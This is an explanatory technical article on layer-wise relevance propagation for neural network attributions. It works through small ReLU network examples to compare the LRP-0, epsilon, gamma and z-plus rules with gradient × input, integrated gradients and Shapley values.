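# Layer-wise relevance propagation: why a greedy, layer-by-layer method gives useful explanations

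## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as the score for "rooster" on a particular photograph. It works backwards through the network, one layer at a time, dividing the score until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. The full set of shares, one for each input feature, is an attribution, and an attribution drawn over the photograph in colour is a heatmap.

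Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in their 2015 paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They objected that image classifiers returned a label without showing which parts of the picture had produced it. LRP runs on an already trained classifier, so it needs no retraining and no labels for single pixels. Bach and colleagues tried it on neural networks and on older bag-of-words classifiers, which summarise an image by how strongly it matches a set of small visual patterns. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where much of this work began, lists later extensions to recurrent networks and k-means clustering.

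### The score and the question

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer below has produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The function that matters most for LRP is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In symbols, the output or activation of neuron k is

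a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k)

where a_j is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, w_jk is the weight on the connection from j to k, and b_k is the bias. Training fixes the weights and biases. Computing all the activations from the input up to the output is the forward pass. A classifier ends with one output neuron per class, and LRP normally starts from that neuron's raw score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities.

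A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = 2·h1 − h2

On the input (3, 1), the forward pass gives h1 = 5, h2 = 4 and an output of 6. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes how much of that 6 to attribute to x1 and how much to x2.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) states the general task in the same way, as choosing one output neuron and finding a number for each input feature that measures the feature's contribution to that neuron. In a linear model, the output is a sum with one term per input, and each input's contribution is its weight times its value. When there are nonlinear layers between input and output, the output is no longer given as such a sum.

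One simple way to get a list anyway is gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Multiplying the gradient by the input takes into account how large each input is. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is (1.05, 10) however much the investor puts into each. With 1,000 in the first investment and 10 in the second, gradient × input gives 1,050 and 100, the amounts that each investment contributes to the total. In the small network, both hidden neurons are active at (3, 1), so the output near that point is 2·(2·x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = 3·x1 − 3·x2. The gradient there is (3, −3), and gradient × input is (9, −3).

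### The backward step

LRP reaches its numbers by another route. It sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron equal to the score and the relevance of every other output neuron to zero. Then it moves down one layer. Each neuron k that holds relevance R_k passes it to the neurons that feed it, in shares that a propagation rule determines, and each neuron j in the lower layer adds up whatever arrives:

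R_j = Σ_k s_jk · R_k

Here s_jk is the share of k's relevance that goes to j. The same step repeats until the relevance reaches the inputs.

Bach and colleagues put two constraints on how relevance passes between neurons. The amounts that leave a neuron must add up to the relevance it holds, and the relevance it holds must be the sum of the amounts that arrive. The total relevance is therefore the same on every layer, from the output score down to the input features, a property called conservation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current that flows into a junction also flows out.

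Biases make the equality approximate. LRP usually treats a bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1, which receives a share of the relevance like any other neuron. That share belongs to no input feature, so the relevance assigned to the inputs adds up to slightly more or less than the score.

### Four rules

Versions of LRP differ in their formula for s_jk. The table lists four rules that cover most of what follows. In it, w⁺ is the weight where it is positive and zero otherwise, and each sum runs over all the neurons i that feed neuron k, including the bias.

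| Rule | Share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | a_j·w_jk / Σ_i a_i·w_ik |
| LRP-epsilon | a_j·w_jk / (Σ_i a_i·w_ik ± ε) |
| LRP-gamma | a_j·(w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) |
| z-plus | a_j·w_jk⁺ / Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺ |

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed to its sum in the forward pass. A lower neuron with zero activation gets no relevance, and one whose contribution has the opposite sign to the sum gets relevance of the opposite sign to the relevance being divided. Because the rule divides by the sum, it can produce very large values when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99.

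LRP-epsilon adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the sign that moves it away from zero. With ε = 0.1, the same relevance of 1 is split into 50 and −49.5. Both shares are half their previous size, and they sum to 0.5 because the constant absorbs the rest. LRP-epsilon therefore does not conserve relevance exactly, even in a network without biases. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sorts the common rules by whether a neuron's outgoing shares satisfy a normalisation condition, which LRP-gamma does and LRP-epsilon does not.

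Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) introduced LRP-gamma in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing relevance among the inputs, so a larger γ increases supporting contributions relative to opposing ones. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0. As γ approaches infinity it becomes the z-plus rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only. The formula assumes that activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. If an activation is negative, a positive weight makes a negative contribution, and the rule would enlarge that contribution instead of the positive ones. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) presents a generalised version that treats the two signs symmetrically.

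Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived the z-plus rule from a Taylor expansion at each neuron in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The alpha-beta rule, from the original LRP paper, divides positive and negative contributions separately and then weights the two parts by α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, it is the same as the z-plus rule for positive activations, so the z-plus rule is also called LRP-alpha1-beta0.

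These rules are still in everyday use. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules on one fixed model, so that any difference between the explanations comes from the rule alone. Many practitioners also use different rules for different layers of the same network.

### One input, several answers

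The small network shows how much the rules can differ. LRP-0 divides the output's relevance of 6 between h1 and h2 in proportion to their contributions, 2·5 = 10 and −4. These already sum to 6, so h1 gets 10 and h2 gets −4. One layer down, x1 contributed 6 to h1 and x2 contributed −1, giving h1 = 5. The relevance of 10 at h1 therefore splits into 12 for x1 and −2 for x2. For h2, the contributions were 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its relevance of −4 splits into −3 and −1. In total, x1 gets 12 − 3 = 9 and x2 gets −2 − 1 = −3.

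LRP-gamma with γ = 1 doubles the positive weights. The contributions to the output become 20 and −4, which sum to 16, so h1 gets 20/16 of 6, or 7.5, and h2 gets −1.5. The contributions to h1 become 12 and −1, so its 7.5 splits into about 8.18 and −0.68. Both weights into h2 double, so the contributions stay at three to one and its −1.5 splits into −1.125 and −0.375. The totals are about 7.06 for x1 and −1.06 for x2.

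The z-plus rule distributes relevance only to positive contributions. Only h1 contributes positively to the output, so it receives all the relevance, 6. Only x1 contributes positively to h1, so x1 receives all 6 and x2 receives none.

| Rule | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | −4 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 7.5 | −1.5 | 7.06 | −1.06 | 6 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 10 | 6.23 | −0.23 | 6.15 | −0.15 | 6 |
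| z-plus | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 8.57 | −3.43 | 6.51 | −2.11 | 4.4 |

The ε of 1 is far larger than anyone would use just for numerical stability, but it makes it easy to see that relevance is lost, since 1.6 of the 6 never reaches the inputs. A bias instead takes a share of the relevance. If h1 had a bias of −1, the output would be 4, and LRP-0 would still assign 9 and −3 to the inputs, with the remaining −2 assigned to the bias.

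LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus all conserve relevance exactly here, but LRP-0 gives x2 a large negative relevance, LRP-gamma a small negative one, and z-plus none. Removing the inputs one at a time does not settle which rule is right. Setting x2 to zero raises the output from 6 to 9, so x2 lowers it by 3. LRP-0 happens to match this effect, and z-plus leaves it out. Setting x1 to zero instead lowers the output to −1, a drop of 7, but no rule in the table gives x1 exactly 7. The two effects, 7 and −3, add up to 4, not the output of 6 that the rules divide between the inputs.

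### Why conservation cannot choose

Bach and colleagues acknowledged from the start that relevance scores can add up to the right total and still mislead. Their counterexample is a rule that splits a linear classifier's score among its terms in proportion to their absolute values. In the sum inside h1, the terms are 6 from x1 and −1 from x2, so the total is 5. The rule gives x1 about 4.29 and x2 about 0.71. These add up to 5, but x2 receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum.

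Montavon and colleagues make the point with two even cruder heatmaps. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels of every image, and the other puts the whole score on the first pixel. Both are conservative and positive, meaning that no pixel has a negative value. They call a heatmap with both properties "consistent". The two crude heatmaps are therefore consistent, but LRP-0 is not, because it produces a −3. On the small network, the even heatmap is (3, 3) and the first-pixel heatmap is (6, 0), which is also the result z-plus computes using every weight. Only reordering the inputs would distinguish z-plus from the first-pixel heatmap. If x1 and x2 were swapped, z-plus would move the 6 to the second position, while the first-pixel heatmap would stay the same.

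Requiring conservation at each neuron, instead of only in total, does not rule out the even heatmap either. A rule that splits every neuron's relevance equally among its inputs meets this stricter requirement and, in a fully connected network without biases, produces the even heatmap. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* lists such a "flat" rule among the standard ones, as a way to make a heatmap coarser. Bach and colleagues suggest an extra constraint, that a larger positive contribution should receive a larger share of the relevance, but this does not determine the exact shares, and LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus all satisfy it.

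*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that a conserving rule can credit an input that has no influence on the output. One example is a network with hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2) and output h1 − h2. When both inputs are zero or positive, x2 cancels out and the output is x1. At (1, 1), the z-plus rule assigns the whole score of 1 to h1 and splits it equally between x1 and x2, so x2 gets half the credit despite having no effect on the output. LRP-0 gives x2 a relevance of 1 through h1 and −1 through h2, for a total of zero.

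The 2015 paper defines LRP as a set of constraints, without an objective to minimize that would select a single solution. This definition allows different algorithms to qualify as LRP even if they give different results. The explanatory content of LRP must therefore come from the propagation rule.

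## In what sense is it greedy, and what would a global solution be?

A propagation rule uses very little information. Samek and colleagues write the backward pass as a loop around a single function that takes the lower layer's activations, the upper layer's relevance, and the layer's weights and biases. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives working code for the z-plus rule with the same three arguments.

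The rest of the network affects this calculation only through the activations, which come from the layers below, and the relevance, a single number per neuron that comes from the layers above. If a neuron has a relevance of 3, the rule splits it the same way whether the 3 came from one neuron above or is the sum of 500 and −497.

### What "greedy" means here

In computer science, a greedy algorithm builds its solution one choice at a time, using only the information at hand, and never revises a choice. Suppose someone has to pay 6 in as few coins as possible, with coins worth 1, 3 and 4. Always taking the largest coin that fits gives 4 + 1 + 1. Two coins of 3 would have been enough, but the algorithm can't reach that solution because it can't undo choosing the 4.

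LRP is greedy in that it divides each layer's relevance using only local information, never revises those divisions, and has no objective for ranking finished attributions.

"Greedy" is a description of the method. Montavon and colleagues use the term "divide-and-conquer" for the theory behind the z-plus rule. A divide-and-conquer algorithm such as merge sort solves the pieces of a problem separately, then combines them into an exact solution to the original problem. But in LRP the pieces depend on each other, because every layer divides the relevance passed down from the layers above, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the combined result solves a problem about the network as a whole.

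People can still score attributions after computing them. Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend comparing propagation rules by "pixel-flipping", a perturbation test that removes features in order of relevance and records how fast the output falls. A practitioner can use this test to choose the rule for each layer, but once the rules are chosen, the backward pass for a given image does not use the score.

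### One expansion for the whole network

There is a global problem to compare this with, and both Bach and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues describe it. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. If the reference x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the approximation is a sum with one term per input feature:

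f(x) ≈ Σ_i R_i, with R_i = ∂f/∂x_i (at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. The difference between the two pictures then contains only the building, and the gradient measures how strongly the classifier responds to each of its pixels.

To make "everything else unchanged" precise, they ask for the nearest root:

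minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0, with ξ a valid input

This problem is fully global because a single choice, made using the whole function f, sets every pixel's relevance, and an explicit criterion ranks the possible choices.

In the small network from the previous section, the output near (3, 1) is 3·x1 − 3·x2. This is zero wherever x1 equals x2, and the nearest such point is (2, 2). The input (3, 1) differs from that point by 1 and −1, and the slopes are 3 and −3. Multiplying each difference by its slope gives the attribution (3, 3).

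This attribution differs from LRP-0's (9, −3) because the two use different reference points. LRP-0 compares the input with zero, and setting x2 to zero raises the output. Compared with (2, 2), the input (3, 1) has a higher x1 and a lower x2, and each change raises the output by 3. Montavon and colleagues point out that at the nearest root of any smooth function, the gradient points in the same direction as the difference between input and root, so no feature gets negative relevance.

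For a linear model without a bias, the nearest root has a closed form and gives feature i a share w_i² / Σ_j w_j² of the score. This share does not depend on the feature's own value, so a pixel with value zero can receive as much relevance as a bright one. The global solution is therefore optimal only in the sense of finding the smallest change that would bring the score to zero, and is not a general standard of correctness for attributions.

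### Why the authors avoided the search

One reason was the amount of computation required. In general, only an iterative search can find the nearest root, and each iteration has to evaluate and differentiate the network. The problem can also be non-convex, so the search may stop at a root that is not the nearest, or find none. Montavon and colleagues thought the search would take too much computation for CaffeNet and GoogleNet, the two large image classifiers they wanted to explain. By comparison, Samek and colleagues report that an LRP explanation takes about three times as long as one forward pass, and they produced about 200 explanations per second for VGG-16, another image classifier.

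Bach and colleagues suggest a search that takes less computation. It uses other images for which the classifier's score has the opposite sign, and narrows down the point where the score crosses zero on the straight line from the input to each of them. Each image yields one root, and one can keep the root with the smallest approximation error or average over several. This method finds roots reliably, but they may not be close to the input.

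The nearest root of a deep network may also be a bad reference point. Samek and colleagues warn that it can be an adversarial example, an input that looks the same as the original to a person but receives a completely different score. Images for VGG-16 have 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so tiny changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a score of 10 depends linearly on the pixels, with weights that all have size 0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the unfavourable direction is enough to bring the score to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, few people would notice the change. The difference between image and root is then a faint pattern over the whole picture, with no object in it, and the expansion spreads the relevance evenly over all pixels.

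The expansion itself can also be inaccurate. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its inputs fall into linear regions, which are connected sets on which the gradient is constant. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) stresses that the root must lie in the same linear region as the input, because otherwise nothing bounds the approximation error. For example, f(x) = 0.1·x + ReLU(x − 1) equals 1.2 at x = 2. Its only root, x = 0, is in a different linear region, where the slope is 0.1, so the expansion assigns 0.1·2 = 0.2 to the input and loses the remaining 1.0.

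Such changes of slope are common in deep networks. Samek and colleagues note that the number of jumps in the gradient grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. When they fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. In Montavon and colleagues' tests, nearest-root expansion lost a large part of the score.

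### Many small problems instead

Montavon and colleagues replaced the single search with one Taylor expansion per neuron. They treat a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations directly below it, and expand it around its own root, a point where the function is zero. A root is easy to find for a ReLU neuron because the sum inside the neuron is linear. The points where that sum is zero form a plane, and a simple formula gives the point where a chosen line meets the plane.

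They also expected the small problems to be conceptually easier. In a network that recognises cats, the method only has to work out which upper-layer neurons represent the cat, without considering pixels. The relevance that reaches the lower layers is already on neurons that respond to the part of the image where the cat is, which keeps the low-level parts of the heatmap coherent.

How much does each step optimise? The neuron h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) from the previous section has the value 5 at (3, 1). Its nearest root is (1, 2), where 2·1 − 2 = 0. Expanding there gives 2·(3 − 1) = 4 for x1 and −1·(1 − 2) = 1 for x2. The two shares are in the ratio of the squared weights, 4 to 1, and the corresponding propagation rule is the w-squared rule:

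share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j = w_jk² / Σ_i w_ik²

The z-plus rule uses a different root. It keeps x2 at 1, because x2 has a negative weight, and lowers x1 until the sum reaches zero at (0.5, 1). x1 then receives all 5 units of relevance. This root is 2.5 away from the input, against about 2.24 for the nearest one. Samek and colleagues derive LRP-gamma in the same way, with a line whose direction depends on γ. The papers use the term "nearest root" for the root on such a line or segment, but a line that crosses the plane does so only once, so fixing the direction determines the root and leaves nothing to optimise.

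The coin example therefore fits most LRP rules only loosely. Taking the largest coin is the best move by some local measure, and among the rules here only w-squared has a comparable property. LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus divide relevance locally and never revise the result, but they do so without optimizing any local measure.

Using w-squared in every layer would not be a simple remedy, because a neuron's nearest root may require negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that finding the nearest root among the permitted points is difficult in general. For large networks, they used a rule adapted to the range of pixel values in the first layer and z-plus in all the layers above it.

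One variant in the same paper does minimise an error. It trains a small auxiliary model to predict a layer's relevance from the activations below, then divides the predicted relevance. The error measures how well the auxiliary model reproduces its training targets, so even this variant has no objective for the finished heatmap.

### A cancellation that the lower layers cannot restore

A network with two hidden neurons is enough for a greedy division to go wrong. It is a close relative of the cancelling network in the previous section, with an input that makes the error large:

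h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1)
f = h1 − h2

When both inputs are zero or positive, x1 cancels and f equals x2. At (10, 1), h1 is 11, h2 is 10 and the output is 1. The table shows how different methods attribute this output to x1 and x2.

| Method | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 11 | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 10 | −9.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.1 | 5.76 | −4.76 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
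| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.83 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| w-squared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nearest root of the whole network | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, baseline zero | – | – | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows use the function as a whole. The nearest root is (10, 0), which differs from the input only in x2, so x2 receives all the relevance. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output over all orders of adding the features, here starting with every feature at zero. Adding x1 never changes the output, and adding x2 always raises it by 1. This calculation takes one evaluation of the network for each subset of features, which means four evaluations for two features and 2^d for d features, so exact Shapley values can't be computed this way for the pixels of a photograph.

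The z-plus rule goes wrong at its first step. Only h1 contributes positively to the output, so h1 receives the full relevance of 1 and h2 receives none. One layer down, x1 contributed 10 to h1 and x2 contributed 1, so x1 gets ten times as much relevance as x2, even though x2 alone determines the output. The error grows with x1. At (100, 1) the output is still 1, but x2 gets less than 0.01.

The first step looks reasonable by itself. In terms of Taylor expansion, z-plus holds h2 at 10 and lowers h1 from 11 to 10, where the output reaches zero. The input (10, 0) produces these hidden values and is the nearest root of the whole network. So the relevance of 1 at h1 represents its rise from 10 to 11, which is due to x2 alone. But the backward pass passes on only the number 1, not the reference point. The next step uses a different reference point, h1 = 0, and divides the 1 between the inputs according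 to their contributions to all 11 units of activation.

No other rule in the lower layer could fix this. If we replace h2 with ReLU(10·x2) and change nothing else, the hidden values at (10, 1) are still 11 and 10 and the output is still 1, but for non-negative inputs the function is now x1 − 9·x2, with contributions of 10 and −9. The z-plus rule again sends 1 to h1 and 0 to h2. The weights, activations and relevance at h1 are the same as before, and h2 has no relevance to distribute. The result is therefore (0.91, 0.09) for both networks, although the correct contributions are (0, 1) in the first and (10, −9) in the second. Any lower-layer rule would have the same numbers to work with in both cases, so it could not give both answers.

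LRP-gamma keeps the second branch but reduces its influence. With γ = 1, h1 gets 1.83 and h2 gets −0.83. x1 receives 1.67 from h1, and the −0.83 from h2 cancels only half of that. A smaller γ distorts the result less, but x1 gets more relevance than x2 whenever γ exceeds 1/9.

The w-squared rule fails too, although it picks the nearest root at every neuron. It divides the output's relevance equally between h1 and h2, since their weights are 1 and −1. Half of h1's share and all of h2's then go to x1, for a total of 0.75. The finished attribution does not compare (10, 1) with any single input, because the expansion at h1 uses the root (4.5, −4.5), while the expansion at h2 uses a point where x1 is zero.

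As in the earlier cancelling network, LRP-0 gets the right answer because it passes relevance down both branches at full size, here 10 and −10 for x1, and the two amounts cancel. They have to cancel almost exactly, because if the rule in the lower layer changed either amount by a tenth, x1 would get a relevance of 1 or −1, as large as the whole output.

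## When do the local steps give an exact result for the whole network?

On the cancelling network, the first z-plus step introduced an error that the later steps could not correct. But a layer-by-layer method can give an exact result. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training neural networks, does this while also working backwards one layer at a time.

### Backpropagation is local too

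Let g_k be the derivative of the network's output with respect to the activation of neuron k. Backpropagation starts with g = 1 at the output and computes the lower layers from the upper ones:

g_j = Σ_k w_jk·g_k, where the sum runs over the active neurons k that j feeds

A neuron is active if its sum is positive. An inactive ReLU outputs zero and stays at zero under small changes, so it contributes nothing. In the small network at (3, 1), the derivative of the output is 2 with respect to h1 and −1 with respect to h2. The recursion gives 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3 for x1 and −1·2 + 1·(−1) = −3 for x2. These values match the coefficients in the formula 3·x1 − 3·x2, which holds near that point.

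Backpropagation is as greedy as LRP. Each step uses only the weights, the forward pass and the numbers from the layer above. Backpropagation never revises a step and has no objective for the finished gradient. Its result is exact because the chain rule guarantees that multiplying the derivatives of a function's parts gives the derivative of the whole, provided we take every derivative at the values that one input produces. Backpropagation meets this condition automatically. The z-plus rule was not consistent in this way on the cancelling network, where it measured h1 from 10 in one step and from 0 in the next.

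### LRP-0 is gradient × input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 is the same calculation written differently. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some coefficient, R_k = a_k·c_k. The rule for LRP-0 is then

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · a_k·c_k

where z_k is the sum inside neuron k, including the bias. For an active ReLU neuron, a_k equals z_k, so the two cancel. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. What remains is

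R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk·c_k, summed over the active neurons

so c_j = Σ_k w_jk·c_k. This is the recursion for the gradient. The starting values agree as well, because the output neuron's relevance is its score times 1. Every coefficient is therefore a derivative, and at the input layer R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Not Just A Black Box* by writing out two successive layers and observing that the activation in one denominator cancels against the next numerator. Ancona and colleagues proved it by induction for LRP-epsilon with a negligible ε.

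The proof also settles the worry about dividing by small sums. A neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9 has an activation of 0.1, so under LRP-0 it has a relevance of 1 only if the output's derivative with respect to it is 10. The shares of 100 and −99 are then the two contributions times 10. Gradient × input gives the same values without division and runs on standard software. In their follow-up paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar and colleagues used gradient × input in their experiments because they knew of no LRP implementation for graphics processors.

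Ancona and colleagues showed that for any nonlinearity φ, LRP-0 runs the backpropagation recursion with the slope φ′(z) replaced by the ratio φ(z)/z. The slope and the ratio are equal for ReLU and for leaky variants that multiply negative sums by a constant, so the equivalence holds for both. Shrikumar and colleagues claim it for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at a sum of 12 its slope is 0 and its ratio is 0.5. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio has no upper limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-epsilon gave no meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoids, and they suspect the cause is these extreme ratios, which concentrate the relevance on a few features.

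### What biases do

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the equivalence as one for ReLU networks without biases. The proof doesn't need that restriction as long as the bias stays in the denominator. What biases destroy is conservation at the inputs. Near a given input, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, and gradient × input covers only the linear part:

Σ_i x_i·∂f/∂x_i = f(x) − Σ_k b_k·∂f/∂z_k

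The gap can be much larger than the score. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 9) at x = 10, the score is 1, but LRP-0 assigns 10 to the input and −9 to the bias.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives all the relevance to the inputs. This restores conservation but breaks the link to the gradient, and can even reverse the sign of an input's relevance. For example, f(x) = ReLU(2 − x) has an output of 1 at x = 1. The only contribution from an input is −1, and dividing it by itself gives x a relevance of +1, although raising x lowers the output. LRP-0, which keeps the bias in the denominator, assigns −1 to x and 2 to the bias.

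DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed as an improvement on gradients, also runs the network on a second input, the baseline, and attributes the difference between the two outputs. Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that the bias drops out of this difference, so it can't absorb any relevance. Under DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule, each nonlinearity passes relevance back in proportion to the change in its output divided by the change in its summed input. In a ReLU network without biases and with a baseline of zero, this rule is the same as LRP-0.

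### Two networks, one function

For non-negative inputs, the cancelling network ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) and the single neuron ReLU(x2) both compute x2. At (10, 1), z-plus assigns the inputs relevances of (0.91, 0.09) on the cancelling network and (0, 1) on the single neuron.

Adding a first layer that applies a ReLU to each input separately removes the restriction to non-negative inputs. The two networks then agree everywhere, and the z-plus attributions at (10, 1) don't change.

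A small change to the example shows how much freedom there is. For any c ≥ 0, the network

f = ReLU(c·x1 + x2) − ReLU(c·x1)

computes x2 on non-negative inputs. At (10, 1), z-plus gives x1 nothing when c = 0, half of the relevance when c = 0.1, and 91% when c = 1. As c grows, the share approaches 100%. The architecture is the same in every case, and no test of the outputs on non-negative inputs could tell these networks apart.

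Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Their practical argument is that training can reach different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting values, and the explanation shouldn't change as a result. Under z-plus, a relevance of 0.91 is a poor way to show that the cancelling network uses x1 twice, because an input that actually drives the output would get the same number. One could still defend z-plus for registering this use of x1, since someone debugging the network may want to know about it.

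Sundararajan and colleagues name LRP among the methods that break the requirement, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim. Neither distinguishes between the propagation rules. Z-plus and LRP-gamma do break the requirement. LRP-epsilon breaks it only slightly. With ε = 0.1, it assigns (0, 0.91) on the single neuron and (0.01, 0.90) on the cancelling network. LRP-0 does not break it in ReLU networks, because the gradient depends only on the function.

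If the network also has no biases, LRP-0 gives the same result as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero. The average therefore equals the gradient at the input, and the result is gradient × input.

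### Shapley values do not compose

Could one do better by computing something fairer than a proportional split at each step, such as Shapley values, and passing those back? Take a single neuron with a bias:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

At (2, 1) the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, either input alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever input is added second gets the full 1. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5).

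We can now treat the neuron as two steps, first the sum s = x1 + x2 − 2 and then the ReLU. The ReLU has only one input, so s gets all the credit for the output's rise of 1. Between the baseline and (2, 1), s rises by 3, with 2 coming from x1 and 1 from x2. These are exact Shapley values for each step, and combining them gives (0.67, 0.33). The backward pass never evaluates the neuron on (2, 0) or (0, 1), so this result doesn't reflect the fact that neither input raises the output alone.

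*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) uses this kind of propagation to explain chains of models in which each model's outputs are the next model's inputs. Its method, DeepSHAP, attributes the last model's output to that model's inputs, divides each input's share by the input's change from its baseline value, and multiplies the result by the previous model's attributions for that input. Chen and colleagues prove that the attributions at every stage add up to the change in the final output. The attributions are guaranteed to be exact Shapley values only if every model in the chain is linear.

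For a neural network, they describe the rescale rule as an approximation that puts all of a neuron's inputs into one group, computes the group's Shapley value exactly, and splits it in proportion to the inputs' contributions. Another DeepLIFT rule uses two groups, one for positive and one for negative contributions, but it would not help here because both contributions are positive. Using more groups brings the result closer to the true Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

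Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a simulated bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies' models. Each company needs only its own model and the attributions that the bank sends it, so none has to reveal its model. They replaced the five features that each method ranked most important, out of 22, with baseline values. DeepSHAP's choices did about as well as those of the best methods that need access to all three models, and DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster. Chen and colleagues recommend it for debugging and for generating scientific hypotheses, but advise against it for high-stakes decisions where an exact method is feasible.

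The Shapley values aren't the only possible standard, either. Integrated gradients gives (0.67, 0.33) for this neuron, the same as the local steps. The two methods also differ for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1 and the Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

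### The rules compared by axiom

Another of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. This is the same as conservation when the baseline is zero and the network has no biases. A further axiom requires zero relevance for any input that the function does not depend on. All four LRP rules give zero to an input whose outgoing weights are all zero. The input x1 in the cancelling network is a harder case because its weights are nonzero but it has no effect on the output.

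The table applies the axioms to ReLU networks, with zero as the baseline.

| Method | Complete without biases | Complete with biases | Implementation-invariant | Zero for unused inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gradient × input) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LRP-epsilon | nearly | no | nearly | nearly |
| LRP-gamma | yes | no | no | no |
| z-plus | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | yes | yes | no | no |
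| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values of the whole function | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Nearly" means that the error vanishes as ε goes to zero. The rescale rule fails the last two axioms only when there are biases. Consider these two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1)
g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

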